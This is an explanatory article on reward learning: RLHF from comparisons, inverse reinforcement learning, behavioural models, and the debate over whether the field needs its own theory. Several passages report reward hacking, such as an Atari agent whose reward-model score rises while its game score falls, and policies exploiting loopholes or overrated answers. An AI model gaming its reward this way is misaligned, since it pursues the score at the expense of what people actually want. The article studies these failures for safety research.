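# Reward Learning as a Separate Subject of Theory: How It Differs from Other Machine Learning and Why That Matters for Safety

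## What reward learning is

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer infers what people want from their choices. It records the result as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step an AI system takes. Engineers then train the system to make the total as large as possible. People supply the evidence mainly by comparing pieces of behaviour and picking the better one, or by doing the task themselves while a computer records them. Researchers disagree about whether this problem needs its own mathematical theory, or whether existing machine learning theory, together with some older work in economics, already covers it. The answer depends on how reward learning differs from two more familiar kinds of machine learning.

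### Supervised learning and reinforcement learning

Supervised learning fits a function to labelled examples. A programmer who wants a spam filter collects messages $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ ("spam" or "not spam"), chooses a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong a guess is, and adjusts the function $f$ until the average loss is low:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The programmer then tests $f$ on new messages. A good score is a guide to later performance as long as the later messages come from the same source. If they do not, for example because spammers have changed their habits, the filter faces a distribution shift, and the test score is no longer much of a guide.

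In reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies a reward instead of right answers, and an agent (the program that acts) finds by trial and error which behaviour earns a lot of reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, where a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Programs that learned from this reward alone, by playing against themselves, have surpassed the best human players. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this approach is attractive because an agent that copies human examples depends on their number and quality, while one that explores for itself can do better than the people who made them.

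The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) writes it as a six-part list, $(S, A, \tau, \mu_0, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states the world can be in and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $\tau$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, and $\mu_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and landing in $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

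Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is in a hallway. It can go left into a small room and clean it, which earns a reward of 5 on the first step. Or it can go right into a passage, which earns nothing, and then clean the large room beyond it, which earns 10 on the second step. After cleaning either room, the robot switches off and earns nothing more. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

| Term | Formula | In the hallway |
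|---|---|---|
| Policy | $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ | Toss a coin: left ½, right ½ |
| Trajectory | $\xi = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$ | Hallway, right, passage, forward, large room, … |
| Return | $G(\xi)=r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ | Right: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Left: 5 |
| Expected return | $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}[G(\xi)]$ | Coin toss: 7 |
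| Regret | $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is a best policy | Coin toss: 9 − 7 = 2 |

The best policy here is to turn right. If the large room were worth only 5, its discounted value would drop to 4.5 and the best policy would be to turn left. Only the reward function differs between the two cases, not the house, so an error in the reward function can change which policy is best.

The same terms apply to a language model. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next word or piece of a word, and a trajectory is a prompt with its complete answer.

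### When nobody can write the reward down

Most tasks, unlike chess, do not come with a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula tends to produce behaviour that scores well without being what the person wanted. Language raises a further difficulty. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of an online textbook, asks which of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, and there is no answer key to check against.

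Reward learning treats the reward function as unknown. Researchers assume that some target reward expresses what people want, gather data that depend on it, and compute an estimate called the reward model, which is usually a neural network. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy on the estimate. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe this as learning *what* to achieve separately from *how* to achieve it. They hope that people can teach a machine to do things they could not do themselves. This hope rests on their explicit assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They concede that the assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where giving the answer is no harder than checking it, but they think it holds again if the user also wants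 an explanation.

### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with human comparisons. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. They could also call the clips equally good. If they said they could not compare them, the researchers dropped the pair. Each judgement took three to five seconds on average. Numerical scores might carry more information, but *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early trials struggled to give fine-grained scores consistently. In the paper's synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

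To get from choices to rewards one needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the target reward shows up in what people choose. The usual one for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $\hat r(\sigma)$ for the total estimated reward along a clip $\sigma$. The probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is then

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{e^{\hat r(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat r(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat r(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(\sigma^1)-\hat r(\sigma^2))}}$$

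The chance that a person prefers one clip to another depends only on the difference between the clips' total rewards. If the totals are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being preferred. A clip whose total is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose total is higher by 4 has a 98% chance. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

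The computer now looks for the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for clear-cut choices is

$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log \hat P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected})$$

Suppose the current reward model gives the first clip a 73% chance of being chosen. The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the person chose that clip and 1.31 if they chose the other, in which case the training algorithm changes the estimated rewards more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is far better, and the plain formula gives such mistakes almost no probability.

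So far this is supervised learning, with a pair of clips as the input and a choice as the label. Reward learning differs from ordinary supervised learning because the engineers then take the score $\hat r$ from inside the predictor and give it to a reinforcement-learning algorithm to maximise. They no longer need the predictions of people's choices.

The procedure is much the same for language models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had labellers compare summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit, and published a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. Their reward model was a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a post $x$ and a summary $y$. The labellers agreed with the researchers' judgements 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

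Policy training then starts from a language model $\pi_0$ that can already do the task passably, and adjusts it to score well. The reward for a whole answer is

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The subtracted term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. If training has made an answer ten times as probable, that answer loses 2.3$\lambda$. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from settling on a single kind of answer. They also say it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, since nobody has checked its scores on other kinds. In a test that used an automatic rating of how positive a text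 was, Ziegler and colleagues found that a policy allowed to move further from the starting model earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

The cycle can repeat, with people comparing fresh answers from the improved policy and the engineers refitting the reward model. This helped Ziegler and colleagues in summarising Reddit posts, where labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time. It made no real difference in their simpler tests of writing style. (A later method, direct preference optimization, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.)

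### Learning from demonstrations

People can drive a car far more easily than they can write down what good driving is. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations for such tasks, and these can be easy to collect. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention vehicle makers that learn from their customers' driving. IRL reverses reinforcement learning, which goes from a reward function to a policy. An observer sees the demonstrator's policy $\pi$, often knows how the environment works, and looks for the reward function $R$ behind the behaviour.

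One could copy a demonstrator's behaviour using supervised learning on pairs of states and actions. But a reward function can still be useful when the environment changes and the copied actions no longer work. How accurate it has to be depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate note that an engineer who only wants good imitation need not care whether the inferred reward matches the demonstrator's real intentions. The match is essential when the goal is to learn what a person values.

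IRL also needs a behavioural model, which in this case links a reward function to a policy. Most IRL algorithms use one of three models, all based on the value of an action. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose a person steers the robot vacuum by remote control, and in the hallway $Q^*$ is 5 for going left and 9 for going right.

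The **optimal** model assumes that the demonstrator only takes actions with the highest $Q^*$, so the person always turns right. This model is simple but brittle, because one absent-minded left turn among a hundred right turns would force the observer to conclude that the two directions have equal value.

**Boltzmann rationality** allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rare:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

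A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable demonstrator. The person turns right 98% of the time with $\beta = 1$, but only 73% of the time with $\beta = 0.25$. When there are two actions, the choice probability follows the same logistic curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, with action values in place of clip totals.

The **maximum causal entropy** model assumes that the demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for keeping behaviour random:

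$$J^{\text{MCE}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r_t+\alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, $H$ is the entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its choices widely, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the entropy bonus. Skalse and Abate defend this odd-looking description of a person with the example of a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. A perfect planner might take the faster route, but someone who sometimes misses connections has reason to prefer the direct one. The entropy bonus roughly captures this preference for plans that still work after a mistake.

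This model and Boltzmann rationality can predict different behavior. Suppose two first moves have the same $Q^*$, but one leaves two equally good follow-up actions and the other leaves only one good one. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each first move half the time. Under maximum causal entropy, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the demonstrator chooses the first move that leaves two good follow-ups about 65% of the time. Two observers who watch the same person but assume different models can therefore infer different rewards.

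Gleave and Toyer describe how an algorithm works under this last model. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance from the kerb. The algorithm starts with some weights and computes the policy that the model predicts for them. It then compares the total of each feature under that policy with the demonstrator's total, raising the feature's weight if the demonstrator's total is higher and lowering it if the demonstrator's total is lower. It repeats these steps until the totals match. Later versions replace the weighted sum with a neural network.

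### Origins and present use

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, partly as a way to work out the hidden rewards of people and animals. Economists had by then been estimating preferences from sequences of choices for more than a decade. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They described the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and found that it is large. It always contains the reward function that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under that function. To choose from the set, they used the heuristic of picking a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

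Meanwhile, researchers also worked on learning from ratings and rankings, mostly on small problems. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled this up to modern neural networks. Their agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movements from human feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. In about an hour, a person could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a good reward formula.

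Reward learning moved to language models in 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons to train a model to continue stories in a given style. People preferred its text to that of the model without this training 86% of the time. Their summarising models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some labellers seem to have used copying as a quick check that a summary was accurate. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues worked more closely with their labellers and had clearer success. People preferred their model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated human summaries. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT applied RLHF to following instructions in general.

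Language models are now trained with both learned rewards and other kinds. For mathematics and code, developers often use a program that checks the answer, so there is no reward to learn. Open-ended requests have no such checker. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) explains that reward models trained on preferences apply broadly to these requests, but need preference data and can be hard to interpret. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer alternative called rubrics, which are lists of written criteria. A second language model marks a response against the criteria and combines the marks into one number. According to Yu and colleagues, AI systems also supply some of the preferences that people used to give. Reward learning is used outside language models too. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers applied IRL to 110 million trips for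 Google Maps, the largest published application of IRL they know of. The researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters for how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

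## The case for a separate theory of reward learning

*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, a series of posts from February 2025, argues that reward learning needs a theory of its own. Joar Skalse, a computer scientist, wrote the posts while finishing a doctorate at Oxford. He wants mathematics that engineers could use to work out which reward learning methods are reliable, and under what assumptions. The case rests on four differences between reward learning and more familiar kinds of machine learning.

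### Four differences

| | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the learner observe its target? | Yes, as labels | Yes, as a reward after each step | No, only choices or behaviour that depend on it |
| What would unlimited data settle? | The best prediction for every kind of input that occurs | The reward of everything the agent tries | In many cases, only a set of reward functions that fit equally well |
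| What is the real test? | Accuracy on fresh examples from the same source | The return that the policy earns | The target reward earned by a policy that seeks out high scores |
| What links the data to the target? | The labels are mostly right | Nothing further, since the reward defines the task | An assumption about how people choose or act |

A spam filter is trained on labels that are exactly what it should predict. In classical reinforcement learning, the agent perceives the reward on every round. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* instead studies agents that must estimate the reward through experiments, some of them costly. Reward learning has only indirect evidence about the reward function because, as Skalse points out, no type of data contains the function itself. Engineers can test a reward model on comparisons held back from training, but this only measures how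 well the model predicts labellers' choices. If labellers are too easily impressed by confident answers, a reward model that also overrates them will do better on the test.

Researchers can check a learned reward directly only where they already know the right one. They can't do this for a chatbot's answer to a personal question, which has no official score. Atari games do have scores, and Leike and colleagues reproduce results from an experiment in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues compared the scores of nine games with rewards learned from preferences. The two matched well in some games, such as Beamrider and Q*bert, and poorly in others, such as Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

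More data will not always help. If a perfect planner always steers the robot vacuum past the small room, worth 5, to the large one, the large room must be worth at least 5.56 (5 divided by the discount factor of 0.9). But the planner would act the same if the large room were worth 6, 10 or 1,000, so even a million more demonstrations would not narrow down its value. Demonstrators who sometimes make mistakes reveal more, because how often they make a mistake is a clue to how much reward it loses. But under the maximum causal entropy model, the reward can still be adjusted using an arbitrary number for each state without changing the behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this as "a fact about the model" rather than a flaw in any one method, and credits the theorem partly to economists writing in 2002.

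Leike and colleagues write that infinite data from the right distribution would be enough to learn the correct reward function, given a large enough model. This claim is best read as being about feedback on outcomes, because they also list ambiguity among the shortcomings of learning from demonstrations. Comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations do. For example, under the Bradley–Terry model, adding 100 to every answer's score changes neither the predicted choices nor which answer is best.

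Policy training searches for whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers the model overrates, whereas using a spam filter involves no search for messages it will misjudge. Suppose a reward model is right about 999 answers, each worth between 0 and 1, and gives a score of 5 to one worthless answer. Its average error is only 0.005, yet a policy that maximises the score will always give the worthless answer. Ibarz and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they froze a trained reward model and trained a new Atari agent on it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its score in the game fell sharply.

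Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents also see new situations as they improve, but the environment gives them the true reward, so an agent that expected too much receives less than it predicted. With a frozen reward model, nothing corrects the error until people judge the new behaviour.

The remaining difference is that reward learning needs a behavioural model, which describes how preferences lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate do not expect anyone to find an exactly correct model, since it would settle many of the main questions in psychology and artificial intelligence. Wrong labels are also a problem in spam filtering, but a programmer can ask an expert to recheck a sample of labels and count the errors, whereas nobody can recheck a sample of choices against the target reward.

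### An earlier programme of experiments

In 2018, Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, described several of these difficulties and proposed to tackle them mainly by experiment. They assumed that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, reasoning that most people learn what others want and that machine learning had already coped with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs.

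They expected five problems as tasks became harder. People might not be able to give enough feedback. The reward model might be wrong about situations the agent had never visited. The agent might exploit loopholes in the reward, which they called "possibly the greatest weakness" of the approach. Some outcomes are too harmful to allow even once, such as an assistant sending an email it should never send. And an agent might behave badly even with the right reward, for instance because it had explored too little. They listed possible remedies for each problem, including continuous feedback during training, a deliberate search for flaws in the reward model, and agents that defer to a person when the reward is uncertain.

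Leike and colleagues' most ambitious idea was recursive reward modelling, for work that people cannot judge unaided. If an agent writes a fantasy novel, for example, reading every draft would take the user far too long. Other agents, trained earlier on simpler tasks, help the user judge the novel by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. The researchers did not know whether the helpers' mistakes would grow from one round to the next or whether the process could correct itself.

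They did not think that complete trust in an AI system was possible or necessary. Engineers can build GPS satellites, they noted, even though physicists have not unified gravity with the other forces. They wanted enough evidence to say with confidence that new systems were better aligned than existing ones. They discussed five routes to trust: careful design, testing, interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks), formal verification and mathematical guarantees. They saw "a dire lack" of such guarantees for the usual neural networks and training methods.

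### The questions a theory would have to answer

Skalse puts guarantees at the centre. His agenda consists of seven questions:

1. How should people express goals to an AI system? The usual choice is a discounted reward for each step. The alternatives include several rewards kept separate, rewards that depend on the whole history, and temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always" and "eventually". Skalse would compare them by what they can express and how easily people can use them.

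2. When are two goals close enough that a system can safely pursue one instead of the other? A strict standard would demand that no change of policy ever improves the result by one reward function and worsens it by the other. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that this is almost never true. Either the two functions rank all policies identically, or at least one of them gives every policy the same value.

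3. How should researchers measure the difference between two goals? Subtracting one set of rewards from the other is misleading. Doubling every reward can produce a large difference without altering a single preference, while two functions with tiny rewards can be numerically close and yet rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and his co-authors have proposed a family of distances, called STARC metrics, to avoid this.

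4. What happens if a system pursues the wrong goal? The loss might grow gradually with the error or arrive suddenly, and it might depend on how hard the system optimises. Skalse also wants to know whether mathematics can pick out distinct kinds of failure. One candidate is Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. Another is the pursuit of things that help with almost any goal, such as resources.

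5. Which learning methods end up with a good reward function if they run for long enough? Where a method does, the theory should say how much data it needs. Where it does not, the theory should describe the errors that remain.

6. How well does a method cope with false assumptions about people? Suppose someone would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days over £100 in 30 days. No fixed discount factor can produce both choices. Hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and more slowly later, can. Skalse asks whether an algorithm that assumes the wrong kind of discounting would still learn a mostly acceptable reward or fail completely.

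7. How should a system optimise a reward function that is only roughly right? If engineers can put a limit on the error, there may be something safer to do than simply maximise.

The questions about goals come first because nobody can prove that a method finds a good enough reward function without first defining "good enough". If all the questions were answered, an engineer could start from a limit on how far people depart from the assumed behavioural model, then work out how far the learned reward might be from the target and how much regret the trained policy could have. In 2025 Skalse reported substantial progress on most of the questions.

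Much of that work concerns inverse reinforcement learning. Data on people's behaviour is far more plentiful than labelled comparisons, so the method would be very useful if it were reliable. Skalse also chose the problem because it is hard, hoping that he could not solve it with a shortcut without learning anything. He set a demanding test, by which researchers should probably give up on the method if slight errors in the behavioural model can cause large errors in the reward.

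By this test, the results so far are discouraging. Skalse and Abate found that even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. They still recommend using the method, but cautiously, evaluating the learned reward carefully and perhaps adding other sources of data. Their analysis mostly assumes unlimited data, a single agent and a fully observable environment. Limited data would not remove the ambiguity. Considering only plausible reward functions might make some of the worst cases less severe, but they have only preliminary results on this.

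### Why it might matter for safety

Skalse's safety argument starts with chess. A program that only imitates strong human players might become slightly better than any of them by combining the best play of many people, but it needs something like reward maximisation to invent new strategies and far surpass them. He thinks that in other domains too, imitation and other methods without reward optimisation keep a system tied to what people already know how to do. So he expects engineers to eventually give an AI system a reward function and let it optimise freely in a large, open-ended domain. They will then need to know whether they can rely on the method that produced the reward.

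Leike and colleagues had made a related point with the game of Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo once played a move that no human would have recommended, and it turned the game in the program's favour. Engineers want such surprises. But an agent that searches freely for reward can also surprise them by exploiting a bug, and they need a way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart.

Chess supports only part of the argument, because its reward doesn't have to be learned. When Skalse wrote, he thought language models mainly automated things people could already do and that the reward-optimisation step in their training was dispensable, but he expected that step to become important again. Developers now optimise rewards heavily in mathematics and code, but those rewards often come from checking programs instead of being learned. The need for a theory of reward learning therefore depends on tasks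 whose rewards must be learned.

Skalse also argues that experiments alone cannot give enough assurance about very powerful systems. He wants numerical guarantees based on explicit assumptions that other people can examine. A mature science of interpretability might provide them, but he thought that field was moving too slowly. Learning theory already produces results of this form, such as upper bounds on regret. These could hold even for a system more capable than any human, and they would not depend on a particular training algorithm. Skalse compares this with game theory, which helps explain conflicts even when nobody involved is calculating an equilibrium.

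Such a guarantee depends on its assumptions, and in reward learning one of them is a claim about human psychology that is bound to be somewhat wrong. A theorem that still holds under moderate errors in this claim would be valuable, because engineers could learn little about a system trained on real people's choices from a theorem that requires an exact behavioural model.

Skalse says the theory concerns outer alignment, the problem of specifying what people want an AI system to do. He acknowledges that it would not help with inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system pursue the specified goal, except perhaps by suggesting what to look for inside the system. He thinks inner alignment may turn out to be the bigger problem. The theory would not help with interpretability either.

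### Progress since 2025

Skalse thought it realistic to develop a "mathematical theory of outer alignment" within about one to three years, between early 2026 and early 2028, if the agenda received a bit more attention. This estimate excluded help from strong AI proof assistants, which could make it sooner. When a reader questioned how much the agenda could achieve, he replied that it might come close to solving outer alignment. If reward learning could not solve the problem, he expected the theory to show precisely why.

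He has since taken up other work as well. He co-founded a start-up, Deducto, and ran it in 2025–26. He is now a researcher at King's College London, where reward learning is still one of his listed interests. *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, part of Shallow Review's survey of the field, lists both him and Abate under another approach, which seeks quantitative guarantees that an AI system's outputs meet a formal safety specification.

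Public money has become available for related work. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced 60 grants for alignment research in fields including learning theory and economics. It had received more than 800 applications, and put the total funding available at £27 million.

The institute's own list of research problems, UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, includes a harder version of Skalse's questions. Here the target reward $R^*$ depends on facts about the world that the agent cannot observe directly, such as whether someone is suffering. The agent has only its observations and perhaps a few human judgements. The institute asks when these data could identify $R^*$, and how much data that would take. If they cannot identify it, researchers might still find lower and upper limits,

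$$\underline{R}\le R^*\le\overline{R},$$

that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions. Skalse and Abate's theorems do not cover this case, because they assume that the agent can see the full state. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, a 2026 paper of that title, extends the problem in another direction, to demonstrators who are still learning.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) also proves that a learner can fit unlimited comparisons as well as possible and still end up with a disastrous policy. This happens when the learned reward matches the long-run value of a situation instead of its immediate reward. For example, a prospector waits for a chance to dig, which comes on one day in ten. A day of digging costs 1. The prospector can then collect gold worth 13 the next day, after which the waiting starts again. This earns an average of 1 a day.

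Digging is unpleasant but leads to gold, so its long-run value is high. Relative to waiting, digging is worth 10 and collecting the gold is worth 12. If a learner mistakes these values for rewards, digging every day appears to be the best plan, seeming to earn 10 each time, because collecting the gold would mean going back to waiting. The resulting policy digs forever, never collects the gold and loses 1 a day.

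Other recent work relies more on existing tools. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) gives conditions under which a reward model recovers the underlying features of its data, up to a linear transformation. Its proof is inspired by one for multitask learning. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) has a similar theorem for the features that matter to the reward. It also reports a practical test of whether the reward falls when a correct answer is made wrong and rises when a wrong answer is made correct.

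*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adopts a convention that picks one reward function from the many that fit a set of demonstrations. An engineer can then compute that function with standard supervised methods. If people do not behave as the model assumes, the computed reward is still well defined, but it may not be the one that guides them.

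## The case that existing theory is enough

Reward learning is an unusual problem, but it may not need new mathematics. One argument is that researchers can convert it into ordinary reinforcement learning and apply existing theorems. Another is that economists have inferred rewards from behaviour since the 1980s and have long studied how much they can learn from such data.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

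A comparison of two trajectories carries less information than their rewards, because the rewards determine which trajectory is better but can't be worked out from the comparison alone. This suggests that learning from comparisons should be harder, and earlier researchers had designed special algorithms for it, each with its own proof. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), Wang, Liu and Jin instead designed a preference-to-reward interface, a program that lets a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learn from comparisons by supplying an estimate whenever the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory.

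The interface starts with a set of candidate reward functions, which must include the right one. It also needs a reference trajectory, which the agent produces by acting at random. It then handles each request as follows:

1. If the algorithm has already asked about this trajectory, the interface returns the same answer as before.
2. If not, the interface computes how much better the trajectory is than the reference according to each remaining candidate. If all the candidates agree to within a small tolerance, it returns the figure from any one of them, and no person has to answer a question.
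3. If the candidates disagree, people compare the trajectory with the reference many times. The interface turns the share of wins into a reward gap by running the behavioural model backwards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, 73 wins out of 100 mean a gap of about 1.
4. The interface discards the candidates that fit the recorded gaps too poorly, and returns the new gap as the reward.

Every answer is too low by the same amount, the unknown reward of the reference trajectory. This is harmless because only differences in reward matter.

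The main theorem concerns the link function $\sigma$, which gives the probability of preferring one trajectory to another as a function of the reward gap between them. The link must be known. It must equal ½ when the gap is zero, and its slope must be at least some positive number $\alpha$ over the whole range of possible gaps. The reinforcement-learning algorithm must also tolerate reward errors of up to $g(\epsilon)$ while still finding a policy with regret of at most $\epsilon$. Under these conditions, the algorithm very probably finds such a policy after the same number of trials in the environment as it would need with real rewards. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of human comparisons is at most

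$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\epsilon)^2}$$

Here $d$ is the eluder dimension, which measures how many mistakes a learner makes, in the worst case, before it identifies the reward function. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $d$ is roughly the number of features, however many states the environment has.

Wang and colleagues apply the theorem to an environment small enough to list in a table, with $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. People here compare single steps instead of whole trajectories. With a standard algorithm called UCBVI-BF, the bounds are

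$$\text{episodes: } \frac{H^3|S||A|}{\epsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: } \frac{H^2|S|^2|A|^2}{\alpha^2\epsilon^2}$$

Doubling the number of states doubles the bound on episodes but quadruples the bound on comparisons. With 20 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the bound on comparisons is at least 64 times the bound on episodes, because the slope of the logistic link is never more than ¼. These are worst-case bounds without their constants, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Still, the claim that little or no extra data is needed is better supported for trials in the environment, which are often cheap to run in a simulator, than for human judgements, which are rarely cheap to collect.

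The interface deals with much of what sets reward learning apart. It recovers unobserved rewards up to a harmless constant. It also helps prevent the policy from learning to produce answers the reward model overrates, because people judge any trajectory on which the candidate reward functions disagree, even late in training, a safeguard that a frozen reward model lacks. Wang and colleagues add that learning the whole reward function beforehand, as the developers of InstructGPT did, requires either good existing data or exploration at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself.

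In practice, checking whether all the candidates agree is easy for a small table of rewards, but engineers could only approximate the check for a large neural network. The interface also treats repeated comparisons of the same pair as independent. Someone who has already said one essay is better than another will probably say so again, so asking 100 times may reveal little about the size of the gap. Engineers could ask 100 different people, but the result would partly measure how much those people disagree. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about rankings of many items. In theory, a long ranking can replace many separate comparisons, but they think one person is unlikely to rank several copies of the same two items independently.

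For one reinforcement-learning algorithm, they also wrote a version that works with comparisons directly and can do better than their converter. Its bound on the number of comparisons grows in proportion to $d$, whereas the converter's grows with $d^3$, although the direct version also needs more comparisons when the environment is hard to learn. Existing theory was therefore enough to solve the problem, but an analysis made for comparisons can reduce the number that people have to make.

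### Preferences that fit no reward

Some preferences do not come from any reward function. Suppose 60% of people prefer summary X to Y, 60% prefer Y to Z, and 60% prefer Z to X. A reward function would have to rate X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, which is impossible. The psychologist Amos Tversky found circular preferences like these in experiments in 1969.

For such cases, Wang and colleagues replace the best policy with the von Neumann winner, a policy that can choose at random and wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In the example, the von Neumann winner picks each summary a third of the time. Against X, it wins 50% of the time when it also picks X, 40% when it picks Y and 60% when it picks Z, which averages to 50%. Social choice theorists, who study voting, have known this idea since the 1960s and call it a "maximal lottery".

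Finding the winner becomes a game between two players, each acting in a separate copy of the environment. A person compares the two trajectories, and the player who produced the preferred one earns the reward. If people only care about the final state, both players can run an existing algorithm designed for rewards that an opponent may change in every episode. If people care about the whole trajectory, an existing algorithm for games with hidden information works with small changes.

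Wang and colleagues conclude that preference feedback is not technically difficult, given what researchers already know about reinforcement learning. They also give two impossibility results as evidence that some conceptual differences remain.

### Demonstrations as ordinary estimation

Statisticians have a standard recipe called empirical risk minimisation. They choose a loss, average it over the data and look for the function with the lowest average, as a programmer does for a spam filter. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write inverse reinforcement learning in this form. For $n$ recorded demonstrations $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$, the average loss of a candidate reward function $r$ is

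$$\hat L(r) = J^{\star}(r) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(\tau_i)$$

$J^\star(r)$ is the highest expected return, including an entropy bonus, that any policy can reach under $r$, and $r(\tau_i)$ is the total reward of demonstration $\tau_i$. The method picks the reward function under which the demonstrator falls least short of this maximum.

With unlimited data, this method gives the same answer as maximum likelihood, the textbook method of choosing the model that makes the data most probable. With limited data, the two methods still agree if the environment has no randomness. If the environment is random, they differ by a term that reflects how lucky the demonstrators were and that averages to zero.

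Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then prove how fast the estimate improves with the number of demonstrations, $n$, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Earlier bounds shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 times as many demonstrations reduced them to a tenth. The new bounds shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so the same increase reduces them to a hundredth. They apply both to the gap between the demonstrator's behaviour and the learned policy's, and to the squared error in the feature weights. If the environment has no randomness and some weighted sum of the features explains the demonstrator exactly, no method can improve the rate for the weights by more than a logarithmic factor.

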